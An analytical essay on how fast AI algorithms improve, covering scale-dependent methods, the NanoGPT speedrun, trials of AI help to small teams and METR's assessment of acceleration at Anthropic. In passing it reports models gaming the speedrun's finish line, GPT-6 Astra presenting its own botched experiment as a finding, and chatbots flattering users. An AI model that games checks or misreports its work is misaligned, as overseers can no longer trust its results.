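Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute every year but never changes its methods. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. But its efficiency stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Much of a long-run estimate of algorithmic progress can therefore come from growth in compute, as Byrnes suspected, so such an estimate is weak evidence that anyone is still finding new methods.

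A scale-dependent innovation can widen the gap between two developers even if both adopt it on the same day. If one developer has a tenth of the other's training compute, its loss is 17% further above the floor than the other's when both use LSTMs, and 24% further when both use Transformers. An LSTM would need about 24 times as much compute to match the larger developer's Transformer as to match the smaller developer's, although the developers' budgets differ only tenfold.

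### Finding large-scale gains with small experiments

A small developer might also fail to notice a scale-dependent innovation. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that help at every scale gave a combined multiplier of about 3.5. They were layer normalisation, rotary encoding of word order, and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing how the words in a text relate to each other. Using other research, the team estimated the Transformer's multiplier at 10 to 50 in large models. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of all historical gains to scale-dependent methods.

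The only method of that kind in the team's experiments was multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It did not improve training efficiency in the small model, and Josephson cited it as an innovation that helps only at scale. A commenter on Josephson's article objected that multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, and the team did not measure that cost. Anyone could have predicted the saving in a large model by calculating its memory use. The objection seems right. The experiment shows that three methods work in a small model, but it is not evidence that small experiments miss important methods.

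The same commenter pointed out that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose final training runs used only about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. At the prices used above for a frontier run, this compute now costs about $14. Even when a method's benefit depends on scale, researchers can predict it from smaller runs if it grows steadily enough. The commenter conceded that these three were unusually large advances, which are easier to spot, and that AI companies' current secrets may be harder to predict from small models.

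The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues support the commenter, even though they warn that scale-dependent innovations are hard to identify early. Their final runs took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017, and clearly showed the Transformer's steeper curve, though they already knew what to look for. They could not determine how large its advantage would become, which matters to a developer deciding whether to risk a large training run on a new method.

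Small experiments have misled experts too. Kaplan's 2020 rule was wrong partly because it came from models that were too small. The researchers also left some parameters out of their count and used a training schedule that didn't suit every model size, so more careful experiments might have avoided part of the error. GPT-4.5 may show a different problem. Another commenter had heard that it reached a good pretraining loss but did badly on actual tasks, which fits the scores in Anthropic's comparison. If so, OpenAI's small experiments may have predicted the loss correctly, but the loss was a poor guide to performance on tasks.

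Josephson answers that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, two hundred chips cost almost $10,000 a day. A start-up can pay for some tests of that size, but a leading developer can run them all the time and so has many more chances to find a method that works only at scale.

That leaves a small developer with the methods that help at every scale, which it can both discover and use fully. Most of them bring small gains. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. A small developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would need 13 multipliers of 1.2 that the rival doesn't have to make up the difference, and more if their effects overlap.

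### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how much people can achieve with tiny training runs. In the contest's code repository, *modded-nanogpt*, Jordan sets the task of training a model on eight H100 chips, as fast as possible, to a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28. In the main track, a model may use about 124 million parameters for each token. The code behind every record is public, so contestants can build on each other's work. An attempt cost about $12 in chip time at the start and 80 cents once the record was down to three minutes.

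| Date | Record | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | 15 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 |
| September 2026 | 76 seconds | 36 |
| October 2026, before the latest record | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 |

The early gains came mostly from existing research. METR (2026) classified the 77 records up to March 2026 with the help of an AI model. Contestants' 31-fold speedup combined a factor of 6.7 from importing published techniques, 3.0 from adapting them and 1.6 from inventing new ones. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Shallow or moderately difficult changes, such as switching to a faster software library, contributed a factor of 21. The records leave out failed attempts, so they can't be used to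 measure how much effort it took to find the ideas that worked.

By January 2025 the contestants had used most of the obvious methods. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July, then fell by a fifth, partly through improvements that nobody had published elsewhere. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists about 75 changes that together cut the time from 214 seconds to 68. Most of them cut it by less than 2%. The Chinese company Caiyun set two records, reaching 76 seconds, with designs it had presented at a leading machine-learning conference, according to TMTPost's *彩云科技：AI团队两次刷新大模型训练速度世界纪录，相关代码已并入官方开源仓库*. Even these designs saved only 3.1% and 3.7%, according to Brunborg's list.

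Then two entries together made training ten times faster. One combined several changes, including less precise arithmetic and a large table of word sequences, and brought the record down to 39.9 seconds. The other was Brunborg's own. While the H100s train the model, the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as extra input and learns how much weight to give them. This made training about six times faster, a slightly larger speedup than all the other records since January 2025 combined. Hanson expected innovation to consist of many small insights, which fits most of the contest but not this entry.

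Brunborg's method is less certain to help a frontier model. Small models learn little from passages they have seen only a few times, such as quotations from *Moby-Dick*, and the table supplies what they fail to remember. A large model remembers more, so it may need the table less.

Several of the earlier gains did carry over. Muon, an optimiser from the third record, was used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The contest also has a medium track, which starts from a 350-million-parameter model and has a target loss of 2.92. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that most of the progress there came from scaling up innovations from the small track, essentially in one step. The gains were only slightly smaller in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says that many of the recent improvements to his nanochat model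 came from the speedrun. But Jordan has warned that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale, and even 1.5 billion parameters is very small by current standards.

Gundlach spreads the contest's 30-fold gain up to early 2026 over the seven years since GPT-2, because many of the methods predate the contest. This gives about 1.6-fold a year with the data held constant, nearly all from using fewer operations rather than running the chips more efficiently. The ablation study implies almost the same rate for models of this size, but the agreement is partly luck, because that study covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to Transformers. For 2019 to 2023, where the periods overlap, it implies a 2.9-fold gain, while the contest's average rate implies 6.8-fold. The ablation study may therefore have missed many small improvements like the ones on Brunborg's list, although some of the difference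 could come from tricks that work only in this contest.

The speedrun therefore shows that people with very little compute can invent methods that large developers want to use. It can't show whether they would find a method that helps only in large models, because such a method would never set a record. Once a record is public, larger developers can use the method behind it too, so the inventors gain no lasting lead from it.

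### Scale-dependence and self-accelerating progress

Scale-dependent innovations also affect estimates of r, the return to research, which determines whether automated AI research would speed itself up on fixed hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says they could be part of a plausible argument for or against such an acceleration, depending on other assumptions. The argument against is that past efficiency gains depended partly on growing training runs, so r would be lower once compute stopped growing.

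Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose researchers discover mixture-of-experts when the largest training runs use 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and at that size it makes training only 1.1 times as efficient. Runs then grow to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, where the same method makes training 4 times as efficient. Counting the whole factor of 4 as research progress would greatly overstate that progress, because the gain at fixed compute is 93% smaller when measured in doublings, the units of r.

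Davidson accepts the argument but thinks it makes little difference to measurements inside AI companies, because they probably compare their methods every few months. In the earlier example, a company measured a 3.3-fold gain on a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Davidson sets that run in 2026 and supposes the company's 2025 model used only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company can train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

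Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers r by about a quarter. An estimate of 2 would fall to 1.5. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which would turn an acceleration into a slowdown. The correction is modest because training compute only tripled between the two measurements, and because the methods of both years use Transformers, so the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't affect the comparison. Even if all the new methods were as scale-dependent as the Transformer, r would fall by only about 35%. The correction should be smaller with more frequent measurements, because training runs would have less time to grow between a method's discovery and its measurement.

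This is a good defence of company measurements, but public estimates of r, such as Forethought's, have to allow for long periods in which compute kept growing. Davidson's correction is also incomplete. It holds the compute for the final training run constant, but without the larger experiments that 2026 hardware allowed, the company might not have found all of the 2026 methods.

Settling the size of the correction would require a company to publish how well its newest methods perform at last year's training compute, along with the scaling curve for last year's methods, ideally for several years. If the multiplier is almost the same at both compute levels, scale-dependence hardly affects r.

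Results from much smaller training runs would also show how much of a leader's progress a small developer could use. In Davidson's example, the multiplier falls from 3.3 to 2.5 when compute falls by a factor of three. If that trend continued at smaller scales, the 2026 methods would be no better than the 2025 ones for training runs below about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A run of that size costs around $420,000, and a developer with that budget would then gain nothing from learning the leader's new methods.

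## Trials of how much AI adds to one person or a small team

In this section, a "small" developer is one that employs few people. AI may help make up for the shortage of staff, but people who use it are poor judges of how much it helps them. The best evidence therefore comes from studies that compare people using AI with similar people working without it, or AI systems with people working on the same problem.

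### One person with AI against two without

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran such a study at the large household goods maker Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 776 employees joined one-day online workshops to develop ideas for new products, packaging or marketing in their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial and one research specialist, like the company's usual early-stage teams. Experts who did not know who had used AI scored each proposal from 1 to 10.

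| | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

Individuals with AI did at least as well as pairs without it, and took 16% less time than individuals without it. Pairs without AI took about as long as individuals without it, so each pair used roughly 2.4 times as much labour per proposal as one person with AI.

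AI also made up for missing experience. Employees who rarely worked on new products gained 0.32 standard deviations from AI when they worked alone, about as much as a pair without AI gained if at least one member developed products regularly. This may be the most encouraging result for small teams, because a team of three or four people usually lacks some specialists.

Without AI, a second person added 0.24 standard deviations. With AI, a second person added only 0.02. If that difference is real, AI reduces the advantage of having more staff. But the standard errors in the published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* imply an uncertainty of about 0.17 on a difference of 0.23, so it could easily be chance. (That version covers 791 people, because it includes 15 with incomplete surveys, and its quality scores are the same.)

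In research, the best ideas often matter more than the average one, and the pairs with AI stand out on this measure, with 15% of their proposals in the top tenth. The published version suggests that AI and teamwork may be especially powerful together. However, two people working separately write two proposals, and if each has a 7.7% chance of reaching the top tenth, the chance that at least one does is also about 15%. On these figures, pairing people up doesn't produce more top proposals per person, and a company with ten times the staff would produce about ten times as many.

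People also have to recognise their best idea. Each participant or pair wrote down five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so only about 37% of the time. AI users still produced better proposals because their ideas were better to begin with. They may have chosen worse because chatbots tend to praise whatever a user suggests.

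These results concern product ideas, not AI research. A proposal for a new razor can score well without anyone building the razor, but an idea for training a model has to work in an experiment. The pairs were mostly strangers who worked together for a day, and the study used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the study, and four of the eleven authors worked for the company.

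### Trials with experienced programmers

Programming is much closer to AI research. Early trials reported large time savings, including one in which programmers with AI wrote a simple web server 56% faster. But that task was short and self-contained, and probably resembled many examples in the model's training data. Other studies counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, both of which AI can increase without more useful work getting done.

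*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which was designed to avoid both problems. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks averaged two hours each. The programmers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

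The tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The slowdown is out of date, because the trial ended in June 2025 and the models have improved enormously since. The programmers' misjudgement of how much AI helped them is still relevant, because AI companies often rely on their staff's own estimates. The error can also go the other way. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI wrote better proposals than people without it, but were less likely to expect theirs to rank in the top tenth.

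In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The newcomers' estimated saving was smaller even though their projects included more small, new ones, where AI might be expected to help more. However, the two intervals overlap too much to draw a conclusion.

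The second trial probably understates the benefit of AI, because the people and tasks that would gain most were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may also have deterred some. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% admitted holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

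*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, gives some idea of how much the choice of tasks matters. It estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the programmer with the highest estimate. The sample includes only tasks that people were willing to submit, so these figures don't measure how much time AI would have saved on the others.

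Time per task is also becoming a poor measure of output. A programmer who has three agents working on three tasks may take longer over each task and still finish more in a day. AI also changes which tasks people choose. METR therefore distinguishes speedups on old tasks, speedups on new tasks and gains in value, which can differ widely. For example, someone might use AI to make dozens of charts that would have taken weeks by hand, but without AI they would never have made most of them.

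METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that models newer than those of early 2025 speed up programmers materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The measured saving, 18% of the time per task, would let a team of ten do the work of only about twelve people. To do the work of a hundred, the team would need to save 90%.

### The expenditure horizon

A team short of people could also hand whole problems to AI agents. METR's expenditure horizon measures how large the budget for a problem can get before a human expert becomes better value than an agent. Suppose a developer can spend its budget on either one to make a program faster. Agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down, while people make steadier progress. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement.

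METR based its estimate on the NanoGPT speedrun. Two leading contestants said they had spent about 142 hours on six records that together cut the training time by 9.8%. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other records and settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that gives its very rough figure of $2,500. The figure leaves out much of the time spent on reading, general thinking and other people's research.

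METR then gave six models the record-setting code from March 2026, continuous access to 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 each. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 made no real progress, as their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1%.

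The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the changes made by the two best models. He would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas, but only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Most of the work was adjusting settings, which is less likely to help other models. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, which it found by studying where the program spent its time. Some other changes exploited the contest's exact finish line, for instance by freezing part of the network just before the model reached the target.

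METR values all human work on the contest up to April 2026 at about $250,000, so even the highest central estimate, $3,300, is small by comparison. But the models in this test are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the estimates rose from zero to thousands of dollars in less than a year of model releases. The test also excluded people working with AI, which is how a small team would normally use it. In principle, such a team should do better than people or AI alone because it can give the agent only the work that suits it, though METR's first programming trial showed that people don't always choose that work well.

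For a developer with few people, the costs may matter more than the horizons. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck, not compute. But experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR attributes much of this to its own set-up, which gave the agents little reason to use the chips sparingly. Even so, a team that replaces people with agents may then run short of compute for experiments.

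In the human data, the labour needed for each 1% improvement stayed about the same as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the growth equation, this would put β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, close to zero, and automated research would accelerate easily. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and the estimate relies mostly on an AI model's guesses about how long each record took.

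### Models compared with skilled people

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues compared newer models with skilled people on tasks relevant to AI research. The models usually matched or beat the people on coding and optimisation tasks but did worse on tasks that need judgement. They failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

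Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Epoch AI would still have rejected all of these outputs or sent them back for revision, so the score does not mean that the models could do 65% of the job.

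Some of the mistakes were basic. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. AI did better on clearly defined tasks. Epoch AI dropped one task, making a simple chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI has since partly automated that step in its daily work.

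*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round in November. None of the six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

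Relying on first attempts is a serious weakness in research, where most ideas fail. One speedrun contestant spent about 20 hours on ideas that failed before finding the one that led to a record that saved 0.7%. An AI that stops at its first plausible result needs a person to reject that result and ask for another.

The need to check agents' work limits what a few people can do with many agents. If checking and repairing an agent's output takes a quarter as long as doing the work by hand, even a free and instant agent can't raise a person's output more than fourfold. Code that passes automatic tests still needs checking. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that had passed a popular benchmark's tests.

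### When the larger rival has the same tools

These trials either compare people with and without AI or compare people against AI. None compares a small team with a large company when both have AI. If AI makes everyone 22% more productive, a team of ten does the work of about 12 people and a company of a hundred does the work of 122, so the company still does ten times as much.

How the ratio changes depends on how much AI labour each side can use. If agents add the equivalent of 90 workers to both, the team of ten has the strength of 100 workers and the company of 100 has the strength of 190, so the ratio falls from 10 to 1.9. If the company can use ten times as many agents as the team, it has the strength of 1,000 workers and the ratio stays at 10. If it can use a hundred times as many, the ratio rises to 91.

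The NanoGPT test is closer to the equal case, because extra spending soon brought little further progress. For the better models, gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so a large company that spent ten times as much on the same problem would have achieved much less than ten times the gain. But a large developer has many such problems and can give each its own agents. It can also afford more of the experiments that took up most of the agents' budgets.

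The expenditure horizon exists only because agents' returns diminish faster than people's. If that stopped being true, agents would remain better value than people at any budget, and a developer could keep increasing its research output by running more of them. Compute would then matter more than headcount, as it does in the growth models.

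## Evidence from inside AI companies on AI-driven acceleration

Trials can measure how much AI helps a person with a task, but not how much faster a whole company's models improve as a result. Only the companies have the data to measure that, including scores for models they have not released. Most of what outsiders have seen comes from Anthropic, which has a large staff and a lot of compute and money. If AI has sped up Anthropic's research, a small developer (in this section, one with little compute or money) has to speed up by as much to avoid falling further behind.

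### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a small team inside the company, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

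Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The evidence that METR could publish consists mainly of scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of ECI. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The public scores alone are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration.

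When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their AECI scores suggested, in which case the later rise looks larger than it was and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores distort the comparison and 1.9 is the better figure for Anthropic's own pace. The public data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

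Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could help other developers speed up. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. If Anthropic is right, part of its speed comes from methods that would also help any smaller developer that learned them.

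Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. So the assessment does not show how much compute goes into building stronger models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, although METR could disclose that it was not AI (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

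When AI worked alone, it did not yet add a great deal to the parts of training that matter most, although researchers saw "signs of life" there. The acceleration METR describes therefore comes mostly from people working with AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speedup over the next year. The analysis of bottlenecks is redacted, so readers can't judge how thoroughly METR was able to look for them.

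### A steeper slope or a single jump

Model size, rather than AI-driven acceleration, could explain the results from the public models alone. By Anthropic's calculation, its AECI scores rose 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a family of larger models, scored 5.8 points above that trend, about five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the trend. If Mythos had greatly sped up Anthropic's research, one might have expected a better Opus, although the two models were released so close together that an effect had little time to appear.

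A company can produce one such jump by training a larger model, without speeding up its research. The scores may also overstate the practical improvement. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the jump into a rise in time horizon from 12 hours to 87 hours in two months. When METR later measured the best public models on harder tasks, their time horizons reached only 27 hours.

The unreleased models are the main evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that adding them raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a separate change of slope, and found that the new slope was still 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times after allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect the research.

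The scores Kaplan published in December support this. Between April and November, after the jump, the best score rose 16 points, from 169.9 for Claude Fable 5 to 186.3 for an unreleased model. The old slope would have given 8 points. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but their scores do not fit a jump followed by a return to the old pace. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast, which would mean the slope is still rising.

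Even a lasting change of slope may not come from AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment in November 2026 with another explanation. nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no change then, but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once, roughly twofold. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one that OpenAI got from large-scale reinforcement learning a year earlier.

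This explanation fits METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. It may not explain the timing, because Anthropic had offered a reasoning model since February 2025, so the delay would have to come from how heavily the company used reinforcement learning. A slope that kept rising would favour AI assistance over a one-off change of method, but a year of scores is too short to show one. Anthropic redacted the internal evidence that might settle the question.

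An industry's total can also accelerate when no single company does, if a faster-growing company takes the lead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this for revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. METR avoided this problem by comparing Anthropic with its own past.

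Whatever the cause, an acceleration at only one company opens a gap quickly. dprkay puts the recent AECI trend at 29 points a year, and dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15. A rival that stayed at the earlier pace would fall another 14 points behind every year, almost a year of its own progress. If the rival speeds up by the same amount a few months later, it falls behind only during those months.

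### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

The first step separates the two parts of effective compute, training compute and compute multipliers. If training compute grows no faster than before, all of the extra progress must come from the multipliers. Let m and t be the yearly growth of compute multipliers and training compute on a logarithmic scale, and let s be the factor by which overall progress speeds up. Then

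$$\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{m_{\text{old}}} = s + (s-1)\,\frac{t}{m_{\text{old}}}$$

The industry's figures are fivefold growth in training compute and sixfold algorithmic progress. These give a t/m of 0.9, so multipliers must grow 2.9 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

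In the second step, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important for discovering multipliers, in a formula called Cobb-Douglas. The pace of discovery is then proportional to the square root of labour when compute is on its usual path. To go 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers need a labour uplift of 4 to 9. (Labour uplift is how many times faster they would have to work without AI to match their output with it.)

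The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a company needs more and more labour just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the uplift is perhaps about 10, though it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 12 in October.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Because of the parallelisation penalty, a company would have to hire much more than ten times as many people to get the same effect. If λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, it would need 46 times as many. A small staff with AI tools that gave this uplift could therefore do more research than a much larger staff without them, provided it had enough compute.

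### Testing the calculation

The result depends heavily on the first number. The table below applies Cotra's first two steps to several of METR's estimates, using the industry's growth rates and attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI.

| Acceleration of AECI | Acceleration due to AI alone | How many times as fast multipliers must grow | Labour uplift needed at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
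| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 15 |

Going from 1.9 to 1.4 more than halves the uplift, so it matters a good deal which reading of METR's 1.4 is correct.

The first step also assumes that an AECI point still represents the same amount of effective compute as before. At the industry's rates, effective compute used to grow 30-fold a year. Doubling its logarithmic growth would make that 900-fold, of which multipliers would have to contribute 180-fold. That is so far above every estimate of algorithmic progress that some of the extra points may have come more cheaply, for example from reinforcement learning on tasks like those in the benchmarks. The true acceleration in research would then be smaller than the acceleration in AECI. (Anthropic's own growth rates may differ from the industry's. If its training compute grew little, as Kaplan's account suggests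 it may have, multipliers would only have to grow about twice as fast.)

The squaring in the second step is a guess about how research works. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives labour an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, which changes the required uplift only a little, to between 3.5 and 7.4. The result changes much more if labour and compute are poor substitutes. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, with equal weights, extra labour can never more than double research input, so multipliers could never grow 2.9 times as fast. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, labour must replace compute more easily than that, or AI must also have helped Anthropic learn more from each FLOP of experiments.

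Experiment compute may also have grown faster than usual. METR ruled out an acceleration in training compute, but not in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, the uplift needed in Cotra's second step would halve, to between 2 and 4.5. Unusually rapid hiring would also lower the required uplift.

The third step depends on how long AI has been driving the acceleration. Suppose multipliers used to grow sixfold a year and now grow 2.5 times as fast, which requires an initial uplift of about 6. If β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.4, sustaining that pace requires an uplift of 11 after three months, 18 after six months and 54 after a year. Cotra's figure of 10 would fit if AI became the main cause only in the summer of 2026. If AI had been the main cause since October 2025, its uplift would now need to be several times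 what even Anthropic's enthusiastic staff report. But ideas may get harder to find more slowly. If β is 0.2, sustaining the faster pace for a year would require an uplift of only 18.

### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic has published several measures of its own, mostly of code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its software, and that in May 2026 it succeeded at 76% of the hardest, least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview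 about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

These numbers don't translate directly into research progress. A 52-fold speedup on a test program does not make a company's real training runs 52 times cheaper, because engineers will already have optimised the code for those runs.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, has tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies. Kwa (2026) starts with a researcher who spent a share w of their time on code before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and nothing else changes, the same Cobb-Douglas formula gives a labour uplift of

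$$U = M^{w}$$

With half of the time on code, U is the square root of 8, or 2.8.

The uplift depends only slightly on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers will spend less time on code once AI speeds it up. An eightfold rise in code output then requires them to write code about 23 times as fast, which leaves them much more time for everything else, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute (an elasticity of 3), they will spend nearly all their time on it, so the same rise requires them to write code only 4.2 times as fast, and the uplift is 3.1.

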